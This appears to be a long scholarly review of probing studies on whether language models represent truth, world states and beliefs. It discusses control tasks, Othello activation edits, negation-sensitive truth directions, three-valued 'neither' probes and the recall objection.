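When a probe predicts a property well, the information may be easy to read from the activations, or the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control task to distinguish these cases. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 labels such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise each word's label.

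| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the second can memorise so much that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang use the term selectivity for the difference between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on random ones. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to matter. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

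*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the control task unnaturally simple. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe built from prompts got 74% of random labels right, although the researchers' other tests had suggested that it was the most selective kind of probe. This made them doubt that success on random labels always comes from the probe alone.

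Controls are most informative when they match a shortcut that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUC than the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

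Controls of this kind don't help if the probe has found a real property that is only correlated with the intended one. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested published truth probes that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts. After they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes may have detected whether the words in a sentence belong together, which matches truth only in sentences without "not".

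### Four decoding results without a language model

Word co-occurrence can account for a surprising amount of what decoding finds. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran four published decoding analyses on static word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of 300 numbers summarising which other words it tends to appear near. "Sharp" has the same list in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". To represent a name or a story, Barenholtz averaged the lists for its words, which discards their order, and did not run the text through a neural network.

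For places and dates, the measure is R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The other two cases use AUC.

| What the probe predicts | Static embeddings | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude of places | R² 0.50–0.59 | R² 0.88–0.91 (Llama-2) |
| Year of death of historical figures | R² 0.42–0.57 | R² 0.79–0.84 (Llama-2) |
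| Pain or no pain in a sentence | AUC 0.85–0.88 | AUC 0.91–1.00 (25 models) |
| Which of 12 emotions a story is about | AUC 0.84–0.88 | No comparison on the same stories |

The first case drew on 39,585 places that Gurnee and Tegmark had used to argue that Llama-2 represents space. Static embeddings can encode a place's location through its associations with other words. For example, eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and western places are closer to the names of American universities.

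Barenholtz then gave each place the fixed vector of its own Wikipedia article, so that places with the same name no longer shared a vector. This raised R² to 0.79 for both coordinates, about the same as the language model Pythia-2.8B. Llama-2-7B still did better on the same places, with R² of 0.89 and 0.90 and a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km.

R² makes these maps look better than they are. Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 or more. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.36 for Llama-2-7B and 0.25 for the article vectors. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, every method predicted its coordinates worse than a constant guess.

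For the 37,539 historical figures, the article vectors reached 0.80 and Llama-2-7B 0.82, a difference too small to be reliable. Neither ordered people from the same century well enough to be useful.

The pain sentences included "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", and the controls included "The footsteps behind me get closer. I feel:". Counting keywords gave an AUC of 0.73, so the static embeddings closed about half the gap between keywords and language models. The static embeddings were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66–0.71), which the language models could do in every case.

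The emotion case is the loosest comparison. The original work decoded emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories that never name the emotion. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 that another model had written under the same instructions. Decoding from the static embeddings gave the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Stories that leave out the word for an emotion still contain the vocabulary that usually comes with it, so even a direction built only from that word, such as "grief", was right 28–33% of the time.

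Language models may still have maps, timelines or concepts of emotion. Llama-2-7B's advantage is real, and much larger models might do better on the harder tests. But a successful probe, even on new items, could be detecting word associations instead of such a representation, and researchers can easily check how much of a result the associations explain.

Propositions allow a stricter test, because the same words can make a true statement or a false one. "Riga is in Latvia" and "Madrid is in Spain" are true, and swapping the countries makes both false. If a linear probe is given only the average of each statement's word vectors, each word adds a fixed amount to the score. The two true statements contain the same words as the two false ones, so both pairs have the same total score, and the probe can't rank both true statements above both false ones. A probe can only succeed on balanced pairs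 like these if the activations depend on how the words are combined.

### The Othello network

The clearest case of a network's internal states meeting the criteria comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board.

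Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E6", with no description of the rules or the board. The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised the games, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

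Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer, non-linear probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probe itself might have computed the board. However, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time when applied to an untrained network, which counts against this explanation. The explanation is even less likely because linear probes succeeded for "mine" and "yours", and a weighted sum could hardly work out the captures of a whole game.

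In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) ran the decisive experiment. They changed one square of the board represented in the network by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

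| Edit, tested on 1,000 positions | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The network predicted moves that fitted the edited board almost perfectly, even when they were illegal in the game it had been given. This result meets all three of Harding's criteria. The activations carry information about the board, the network uses that information to choose moves, and after an edit the activations misrepresent the real board, which explains the resulting mistakes. Other researchers have since found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025).

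Chalmers concludes that the network in effect has propositional attitudes, such as one to the proposition that a black disc is on E4. These attitudes are modest, and in two respects the network is closer to a very elaborate thermostat than to a person thinking about a board. First, the probes use a separate direction for each state of each square, so the edits don't show that the network combines a general concept of "mine" with a concept of E4. Second, the network has no evident way to suppose that a disc is on E4, or to want one there, without treating it as being there.

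### Objections to editing activations

Edits can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and a network's response to them may be a poor guide to how it usually works. The Othello results partly answer this objection. Some of the edited boards could not arise through any legal sequence of moves, yet the network's predictions still followed the rules for those boards and included nearly all the legal moves. If the edits had only disrupted the network, its predictions would probably have been worse.

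An edit might also change a model's output by disrupting something other than its target. Harding gives the example of a model that has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". If researchers remove the information that "man" is singular and the model stops preferring "waves" to "wave", the model may have been using that information, or the edit may have scrambled its analysis of the sentence. Harding proposes checking that probes for other properties give the same readings after the edit, although nobody can check every property.

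In other cases, an edit may directly push the model towards certain outputs. When Anthropic amplified a direction linked to the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model kept talking about the bridge. The direction may represent the bridge, or a strong enough push towards any set of related words may have a similar effect. The Othello edits are harder to explain this way. A new disc on E6 makes different moves legal depending on the other discs, so a fixed push towards certain moves would give the wrong answer on most boards.

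Chalmers describes an intermediate case in which researchers changed the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". An edit to the proposition itself should work in both directions, so this one seems to have changed what the model outputs after the tower's name, along with some consequences of that change.

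The Othello edits have their own weakness because the researchers made them at many layers. *MetaOthello* (2026), which repeated the experiment on variants of the game, warns that this gives the strongest effect but "may over-intervene". Li and colleagues edited many layers because, after a change at a single layer, later layers can still draw on the unedited board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that several layers read and write on, so one layer is enough to read the board but may not be enough to control it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes it harder to say exactly which state represents the board.

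A successful edit shows that the network's representation of the board can determine its moves, but not that it did so in the unedited game. From about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are empty, simpler circuits can find legal moves without using the whole board. Yet the edits still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average. To test whether the network relies on the board in unedited games, researchers would have to remove the information about the board and see whether the network still predicts legal moves.

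### Is belief only a useful description?

Some philosophers would say that these experiments should examine a chatbot's behaviour instead of its internal states. According to interpretivism, a view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it makes good sense of its behaviour. Saying that a chatbot believes that Riga is in Latvia then means that this description helps predict what it will do, such as suggesting Latvian trains to someone visiting Riga. Nothing inside the chatbot has to correspond to the belief. Someone who thinks that talk of belief is merely useful can point out that a complete account of the chatbot's calculations would predict every answer without mentioning beliefs.

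Chalmers accepts that such an account may be possible in principle, but replies that it would be too complicated for people to follow, would not give the reasons for an action, and would miss patterns shared by many different calculations. He also expects researchers to replace the everyday words "belief" and "desire" with more precise ones. He thinks the dispute over which systems really believe things is partly about which of several meanings to give "belief".

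A more sceptical position is that even the useful description is misleading. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no real knowledge, because all it basically does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and tracking the truth helped them do so. The Othello network supports their reply, because it was trained only to predict moves but learned to track the board. This doesn't show that a chatbot tracks the truth about the world, which is much harder to do from text than following a game with fixed rules.

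Herrmann and Levinstein would attribute beliefs to a model only if doing so helped to explain it, and they are open to finding that no state qualifies. They look inside the model because its behaviour provides too little evidence of belief. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by asking the person to pick one and paying a dollar if it happens, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. Models also change their answers when a question is reworded. Chalmers suggests that in such cases the model makes different judgements at different times, so there may be no stable belief.

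These views differ on what could count as an unexpressed proposition. Suppose a chatbot denies knowing where a meeting will take place, while an activation represents that it is in Riga. If belief is defined by behaviour, the chatbot believes that the meeting is in Riga only if the belief shows in something else it does, such as which flights it recommends. On the view that belief is an internal state, the activation could count even if it has never shown in any conversation. In practice, the same experiment may serve both views. If changing the activation from Riga to Tallinn also changes the recommended flights, the experiment has found both the behaviour that the first view requires and the internal state that produces it.

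## Whether models mark statements as true, false or neither

Since 2023, researchers have looked inside models for a truth direction, which separates a model's activations for true statements, such as "Riga is in Latvia", from those for false ones, such as "Riga is in Spain". They have found truth directions in many models, but they disagree about whether these directions represent truth and whether models have a separate mark for statements that are neither true nor false.

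### How negation broke the first truth probes

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount the early work in *Truth is Universal*. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave a model one statement at a time and trained a small neural network to tell from the model's activations whether the statement was true. Burns and colleagues (2023) found a truth direction in the activations without true/false labels. Marks and Tegmark then argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that large enough models represent truth linearly, and introduced the mean-difference probe, a very simple way to find the direction.

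This probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones, the direction would be (2, −1). A new statement with the activation (2.5, 1) would score 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The point halfway between the two averages, (2, 1.5), would score only 2.5, so the probe would label the new statement true. Because the probe only compares two averages, it can learn little of the task by itself.

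The first worry is that such a probe detects wording rather than truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training classifiers on the words alone. On most of the data sets, these classifiers did no better than chance. For example, a classifier trained on plain and negated statements about cities was right 50% of the time on negated statements about Spanish words, while mean-difference probes reached 96% in Llama-2-13B and 99% in Llama-2-70B. But after training on "larger than" statements, the wording classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned that a large first number goes with "true". The 13B probe was right only 7% of the time on the same test, so it may have learned the same shortcut. The 70B probe was right 55% of the time.

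The direction also depends on what the model has learned. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, and the AUC of their probes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

Negation, which had defeated the published probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested, was a more serious problem. Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions instead of one. They approximate an activation as

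h = topic average + t × G + t × n × P,

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction. P is a direction whose meaning flips when the statement contains "not".

| Statement | t | n | Activation without the topic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | 1 | 1 | G + P |
| Riga is in Spain | −1 | 1 | −G − P |
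| Riga is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | G − P |
| Riga is not in Latvia | −1 | −1 | −G + P |

The product t × n is the truth value of the statement with any "not" removed, so "Riga is not in Latvia" gets the same P part as "Riga is in Latvia".

A mean-difference probe trained on the two plain statements finds the direction 2(G + P). If G and P are at right angles and have lengths g and p, the probe gives "Riga is not in Spain" a score of 2(g² − p²) and "Riga is not in Latvia" a score of −2(g² − p²). The true negated statement therefore scores higher if G is longer than P, both score zero if the lengths are equal, and the false one scores higher if P is longer.

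Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B on five topics and tested them on a sixth. G separated true from false statements, whether plain or negated. P also worked for plain statements but was almost always wrong for negated ones. Some statements, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", varied along G but not along P.

### From reversed to correct within one model

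Whether G or P is longer depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes ranked negated statements correctly.

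The two lengths changed as the formula requires. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that G accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. This suggests that the early layers represent whether Riga and Latvia go together, and that the later layers incorporate the "not".

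In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, halfway through its layers. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new plain facts but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. A general direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but the probe trained only on plain statements had found the wrong direction.

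Bao and colleagues found that their probes transferred from plain to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that the earlier failures came from weaker models rather than from bad probes. This is plausible, but they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success and tested each model at only one layer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in its chat version. A deeper layer might have given a better result.

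A correct mark at the middle layers does not guarantee a correct answer. Recent chatbots often still reply "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, as Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*

### "And", "or" and longer chains

Results for "and" and "or" differ between studies. Bürger and colleagues fitted G only to simple statements and report that it also works for statements with "and" and "or". In Bao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements transferred to both, but clearly better to "and" than to "or" on three of the six topics.

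The models' own answers differ much more. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked several chat models to label statements "True" or "False" and counted correct answers:

| Model | Plain | Negated | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 94% | 93% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 94% | 94% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 81% |
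| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The two smallest models were close to guessing on "or" statements. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B still worked on new statements that included "and" and "or", but they did best at layer 16 rather than layer 14. The model may compute the truth of an "or" statement but fail to use it in its answer.

Another possible explanation is that a model never works out "and" or "or" but adds up a truth signal from each part. Two true parts then give 2, one gives 1 and none gives 0. True "and" statements would score 2 and false ones 1 or 0, while true "or" statements would score 2 or 1 and false ones 0. Every true statement would score higher than every false one in the same set, so a probe would have a perfect AUC on both sets. But it would give the same score to "Riga is in Latvia and Madrid is in Norway", which is false, and "Riga is in Latvia or Madrid is in Norway",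 which is true. Researchers could rule this out by mixing such pairs in one test set.

Statements that take more steps to evaluate are even harder for probes. Poulis and colleagues' probes for simple city statements worked on two facts joined by "and", but failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on the same kind of statement with only two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on these, while one trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore carry some information about whether the count is right, but not along the direction that works for simple facts. In arithmetic, the probes did well on one operation and got steadily worse with two and three.

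Even for simple facts, the direction changes with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the best direction at early and middle layers was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question.

### One truth direction or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* whether different kinds of truth share a direction. They collected statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction and by ordinary moral standards. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind transferred well to the others, but mostly failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person (AUC of about 0.55). Training on all the data together produced a direction that worked in every case.

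They then removed the shared directions from the activations and trained new probes, each on one kind of statement. Each probe was still accurate on its own kind but dropped towards chance on the others, so both general and specialised truth directions exist.

In the steering test, pushing the activations along a specialised direction increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing them along the general direction slightly reduced it. The general direction is the best candidate for a truth value in the logician's sense, since it applies to any subject, but there is weaker evidence that the model uses it. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode general truth without relying on it to answer truthfully.

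### Adding a third class

All these probes divide statements into two groups. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose three groups: true, false and neither. They reject three assumptions behind the earlier work.

1. **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis.** A probe built on this assumption has to call every statement more or less true or false, including those about which the model has no information.
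2. **The labels match what the model knows.** Anyone with a map can see that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never met Bissau in training has no basis for marking it so. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because either the model may be uncertain or the probe may be poor.
3. **The last token carries the verdict.** In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until "Latvia" appears. A probe that reads only the full stop relies on the model to have carried the verdict there.

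Vicidomini's results support the objection about labels. On 45 common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could complete by itself, a single direction had an AUC of 0.938. On more obscure facts, the AUC was 0.792, and the model could complete only 32% of a sample of them. Without a measure of what the model knows, a reader could attribute the lower AUC to a weak truth direction rather than a lack of knowledge.

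To get statements that no model could know, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names for places, drugs and words:

| Subject | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Mâcon is located in France. | The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador. | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Drugs | PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors. | Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina. | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
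| Words | Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay. | Towner is not a type of a resident. | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

Each subject has thousands of statements, about half of which contain "not". The researchers tested sixteen open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Their method treats a statement as a bag of tokens, only a few of which need to indicate whether it is true, false or neither. For "true", the researchers first use a classifier to find tokens that occur in true statements and not in the others. They keep the highest-scoring tokens from the part that completes the statement, such as "Latvia", and train a final classifier on those. They repeat this for "false" and "neither", then combine the three scores into probabilities. Finally, conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled statements to set how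 strong the evidence must be for a single label.

This probe classified statements better than the older ones and transferred better from one subject to another. The older probes often confidently labelled invented statements true or false. The comparison is slightly unfair, because they were trained only on true and false statements and could indicate "neither" only by failing to settle on one of the two. A three-class probe that read only the last token did about as well on that token but worse on the whole sentence. Asking the models directly also worked poorly, because they tended to favour one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, chose "false" too often.

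### Steering towards "true"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether the models use these directions by giving the models unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is located in". They shifted the activation at the last token along the direction for "true", once forwards and once backwards, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right ending and of a random ending of the same length.

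Suppose the forward push raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and of the random ending by 0.2, and the backward push lowers them by 0.4 and 0.1. The difference between the pushes is 0.9 for "Latvia" and 0.3 for the random ending. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.6 as the effect specific to the right ending. The subtraction matters because a strong push disturbs the whole output.

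The researchers divided this specific effect by the unexplained variation in the measurements to compare models. The average was 0.44 for the three-class probe, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' probe and 0.16 for the mean-difference probe. The measure ignores the sign of the effect, so by itself it shows that the direction affects right endings in particular, but not whether pushing towards "true" makes them more or less likely.

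They steered only along directions for "true", so the evidence for the "neither" direction comes from classification and not from intervention. The case for a third status depends on that direction.

### How much the effective rank shows

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. They measured this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills. The average for the three-class probe was 1.93. Two directions on one line would give 1, and two equally long directions at right angles would give 2. They conclude that models encode true and false as related concepts rather than as opposite ends of one scale.

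The number is solid, but the conclusion doesn't follow as easily as it seems to. The classifier for "true" has to separate true statements from both the false and the invented ones, and so it has a reason to use anything that sets real names apart from invented names. The classifier for "false" has the same reason. Consider a model with one ordinary truth axis and a separate signal for familiar names:

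| Statement | Truth | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 |
| False | −1 | 1 |
| Invented | 0 | −1 |

A mean-difference probe for "true" subtracts the average of the other two rows, (−0.5, 0), from (1, 1), giving the direction (1.5, 1). The probe for "false" gives (−1.5, 1). The cosine between them is about −0.38, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. The two directions span two dimensions even though truth and falsehood in this model are exact opposites on one axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a different kind of classifier, but it had to solve the same problem. Training one probe on true against false statements and another on real against invented names would be a better test of whether the truth axis has two independent ends.

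Their definition of "neither" also differs from the logician's. They count a statement as neither true nor false for a model if the model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. But this can also happen in ordinary two-valued logic with degrees of belief. If a model treats a statement as settled only when its probability is at least 0.8, and it gives a statement 0.5, then neither the statement nor its negation reaches the threshold, though the statement is still true or false. Ciucci and Dubois warned against this mistake of treating "unknown" as a truth value.

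### What the third signal might stand for

The statement "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" contains unfamiliar names, and a model has no information about whether it is true. Many philosophers would also say that it has no truth value, because neither place exists. Every "neither" statement in the study has all three features, so the probe could have learned to detect any of them. Only detecting the lack of a truth value would point towards a logic with gaps or a third value.

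There is independent evidence that models encode whether they know an answer. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) put each question to a model several times and labelled it "known" if every answer was right and "unknown" if every answer was wrong. Linear probes on the activations predicted the label with high accuracy from the middle layers on. Such a signal would pick out the invented statements without a third truth value. However, it could itself be a signal for unfamiliar names, since models know most about the things that appear most often in their training data.

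Fiction helps to separate these possibilities because its names can be familiar even though they refer to nothing real. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, including Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) added statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", about SpongeBob's home in the cartoon. If the models had one mark for "no truth value", they should represent fictional and invented statements alike, and both differently from statements of fact.

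In the same sixteen models, the activations for invented statements were close to those for true and false ones, while those for fictional statements were further away. Spelling doesn't fully explain this difference. The fictional words in the dictionary set had the most unusual letter patterns, but fictional statements were least distant in that set.

This counts against a shared mark for missing truth values, but it doesn't fit well with a strong signal for unfamiliar names either, since one might expect invented names to stand out most. The measure may be too coarse to settle whether such a signal exists. It compares all of the thousands of numbers in each activation, most of which have nothing to do with truth or familiarity, and the three-class probe shows that some direction distinguishes the invented statements.

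Fictional statements may also be poor examples of statements that are neither true nor false. Most people would call "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" true, taking "in the story" for granted. Some models seem to treat such statements similarly, since Ying and colleagues' probes transferred between truths of fiction and truths of fact.

### Relabelling invented statements as true

Dies and colleagues also tested how stable the line between true and not true is. They trained the probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with the invented statements relabelled as true. The table gives the share of genuinely true test statements that the first probe classified as true and the retrained probe classified as not true, pooled over the models.

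| Relabelled as true | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Fictional statements | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random numbers in place of activations | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

Dies and colleagues' results show that a straight boundary does not reliably separate true and invented statements from false and fictional ones, especially for word definitions. The researchers describe the lost statements as retracted beliefs, but retraining a probe does not change the model.

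A second version of the experiment did change the models' answers. The researchers put 100 invented statements before a question about a true one and asked whether it was true, false or neither. The share of true statements that a model accepted without the preamble but rejected with it was 36.3% for cities, 27.1% for drugs and 21.4% for words. With fictional statements in the preamble, the share was 26.1%, 24.6% and 18.4%. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. The difference is consistent across subjects, but for drugs and words it is small compared with the effect that both preambles share. A preamble of 100 ordinary true statements would help show how much of that shared effect comes from length alone.

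### Recall rather than truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, regardless of whether that leads to a true answer. This is a different objection, and it applies to the word "true" as much as to "neither".

The researchers had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and sorted the wrong answers into two groups. In one group, the model makes something up without drawing much on the name, as when it gives a birthplace for the little-known Brenda Johnston. In the other, it follows a strong but misleading association, as when it says that Obama was born in Chicago. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted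 as associated if this change was larger than the average change for correct answers.

Probes then had to separate correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUC values:

| What the detector used | Errors without association | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B, activation at the last token | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B, how often people look up the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

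A detector that used only the subject's popularity did nearly as well on unassociated errors as the probe on Llama's activations. Much of the apparent truth signal in such tests could therefore reflect the model's previous exposure to the subject. Associated errors are not rare, making up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects, compared with 1% about the least popular.

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how strongly the answer depended on the name, so associated errors and correct answers would be expected to share that dependence. They acknowledge this, but point out that disrupting the activations in other places also affected the two groups similarly. An AUC of 0.69 is above chance, so the activations contain some further information about correctness.

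The result is less damaging to the idea that models represent what they take to be true. If Llama has wrongly learned that Obama was born in Chicago, a signal for what it holds true should look the same for that error as for a correct answer. That would be a problem for someone using the signal to check facts, but not for a theory of the model's beliefs. To separate belief from recall, researchers need statements for which belief and recall would produce different results, such as one that the model rejects even though its terms are strongly associated. Some negated statements also qualify. "Riga is not in Spain" is true although Riga and Spain are not strongly associated, and the middle-layer probes rank such statements correctly. Recall alone can't explain that, but recall combined with a step that applies "not" could.

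The favourable results also come mostly from tidy sentences that researchers wrote. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more realistic datasets from the models' own outputs and found that earlier findings carried over to them only with difficulty.

### What a decisive test would need

The recall objection could also explain the three-class probe simply, since true statements would trigger a matching memory, false ones a conflicting memory and invented ones none. To distinguish this from three-valued logic, a test has to vary familiarity, knowledge and truth value separately. The table shows when a "neither" signal should appear, depending on what it represents.

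| Statement | Unfamiliar names | Ignorance | No truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real but obscure village is in its actual country, which the model doesn't know | Yes | Yes | No |
| The number of stars in the Milky Way is even | No | Yes | No |
| Mary has stopped smoking, after a text that says she never smoked | No | No | Yes |
| Staakess is in Marbate, after a text that says it is | Yes | No | No |

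Researchers could test a probe trained on invented names, as in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's study, on all four kinds of statement without further training. If it responded only to the statement about Mary, the case for a truth gap would be much stronger.

Compound statements would then show which rules apply. Under Kleene's tables, "Staakess is in Marbate or it isn't" gets the middle value, but a signal for ignorance should be absent because the whole statement is certainly true. Testing "not" wouldn't help, because negating a statement with the middle value leaves that value unchanged, and negating an unknown statement leaves it unknown. The test would have to use a model that handles "or" well, such as Llama-3.1-70B, since a failure in Llama-3.1-8B could reflect its trouble with "or".

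Researchers would also have to steer the model along the "neither" direction while it responds to a question it can normally answer, such as whether Riga is in Latvia. If the direction represents ignorance, the model should start responding "I don't know". If it represents a missing truth value, the model should instead object to the question, as a person might when asked whether Mary has stopped doing something she never did.

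## Whether models hold degrees of belief

A middle score on a truth probe might mean that a model is half sure of a statement. It might also mean very little, because most of the graded values in a language model measure something other than how strongly it believes a statement.

### Four numbers that look like confidence

There are at least four ways to get a number between 0 and 1 for "Riga is in Latvia". The most direct is the probability of "Latvia" as the next token. Suppose a model gives "Latvia" a probability of 0.6 after "Riga is in" and 0.98 after "Riga is the capital city of the country of". Riga's location is the same in both cases, but fewer other words fit after the longer prompt.

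In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave a small model the words "A computer is not an". The probability of "airplane" was only 0.0055, but they estimated that about 53 plausible continuations had to share the probability, so the low number doesn't show that the model believed computers are airplanes. After correcting for this, they got 0.58 for "airplane", compared with 0.001 after "A computer is an". Even the corrected numbers only estimate whether a word is an acceptable continuation.

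Asking "Is Riga in Latvia?" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" removes most of this competition. But the result now depends on how the question is phrased and on any general bias the model has towards either word.

A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. It learns to produce these statements in training, as it does its other text, and they are often coarse. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B state 960 probabilities, and 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05.

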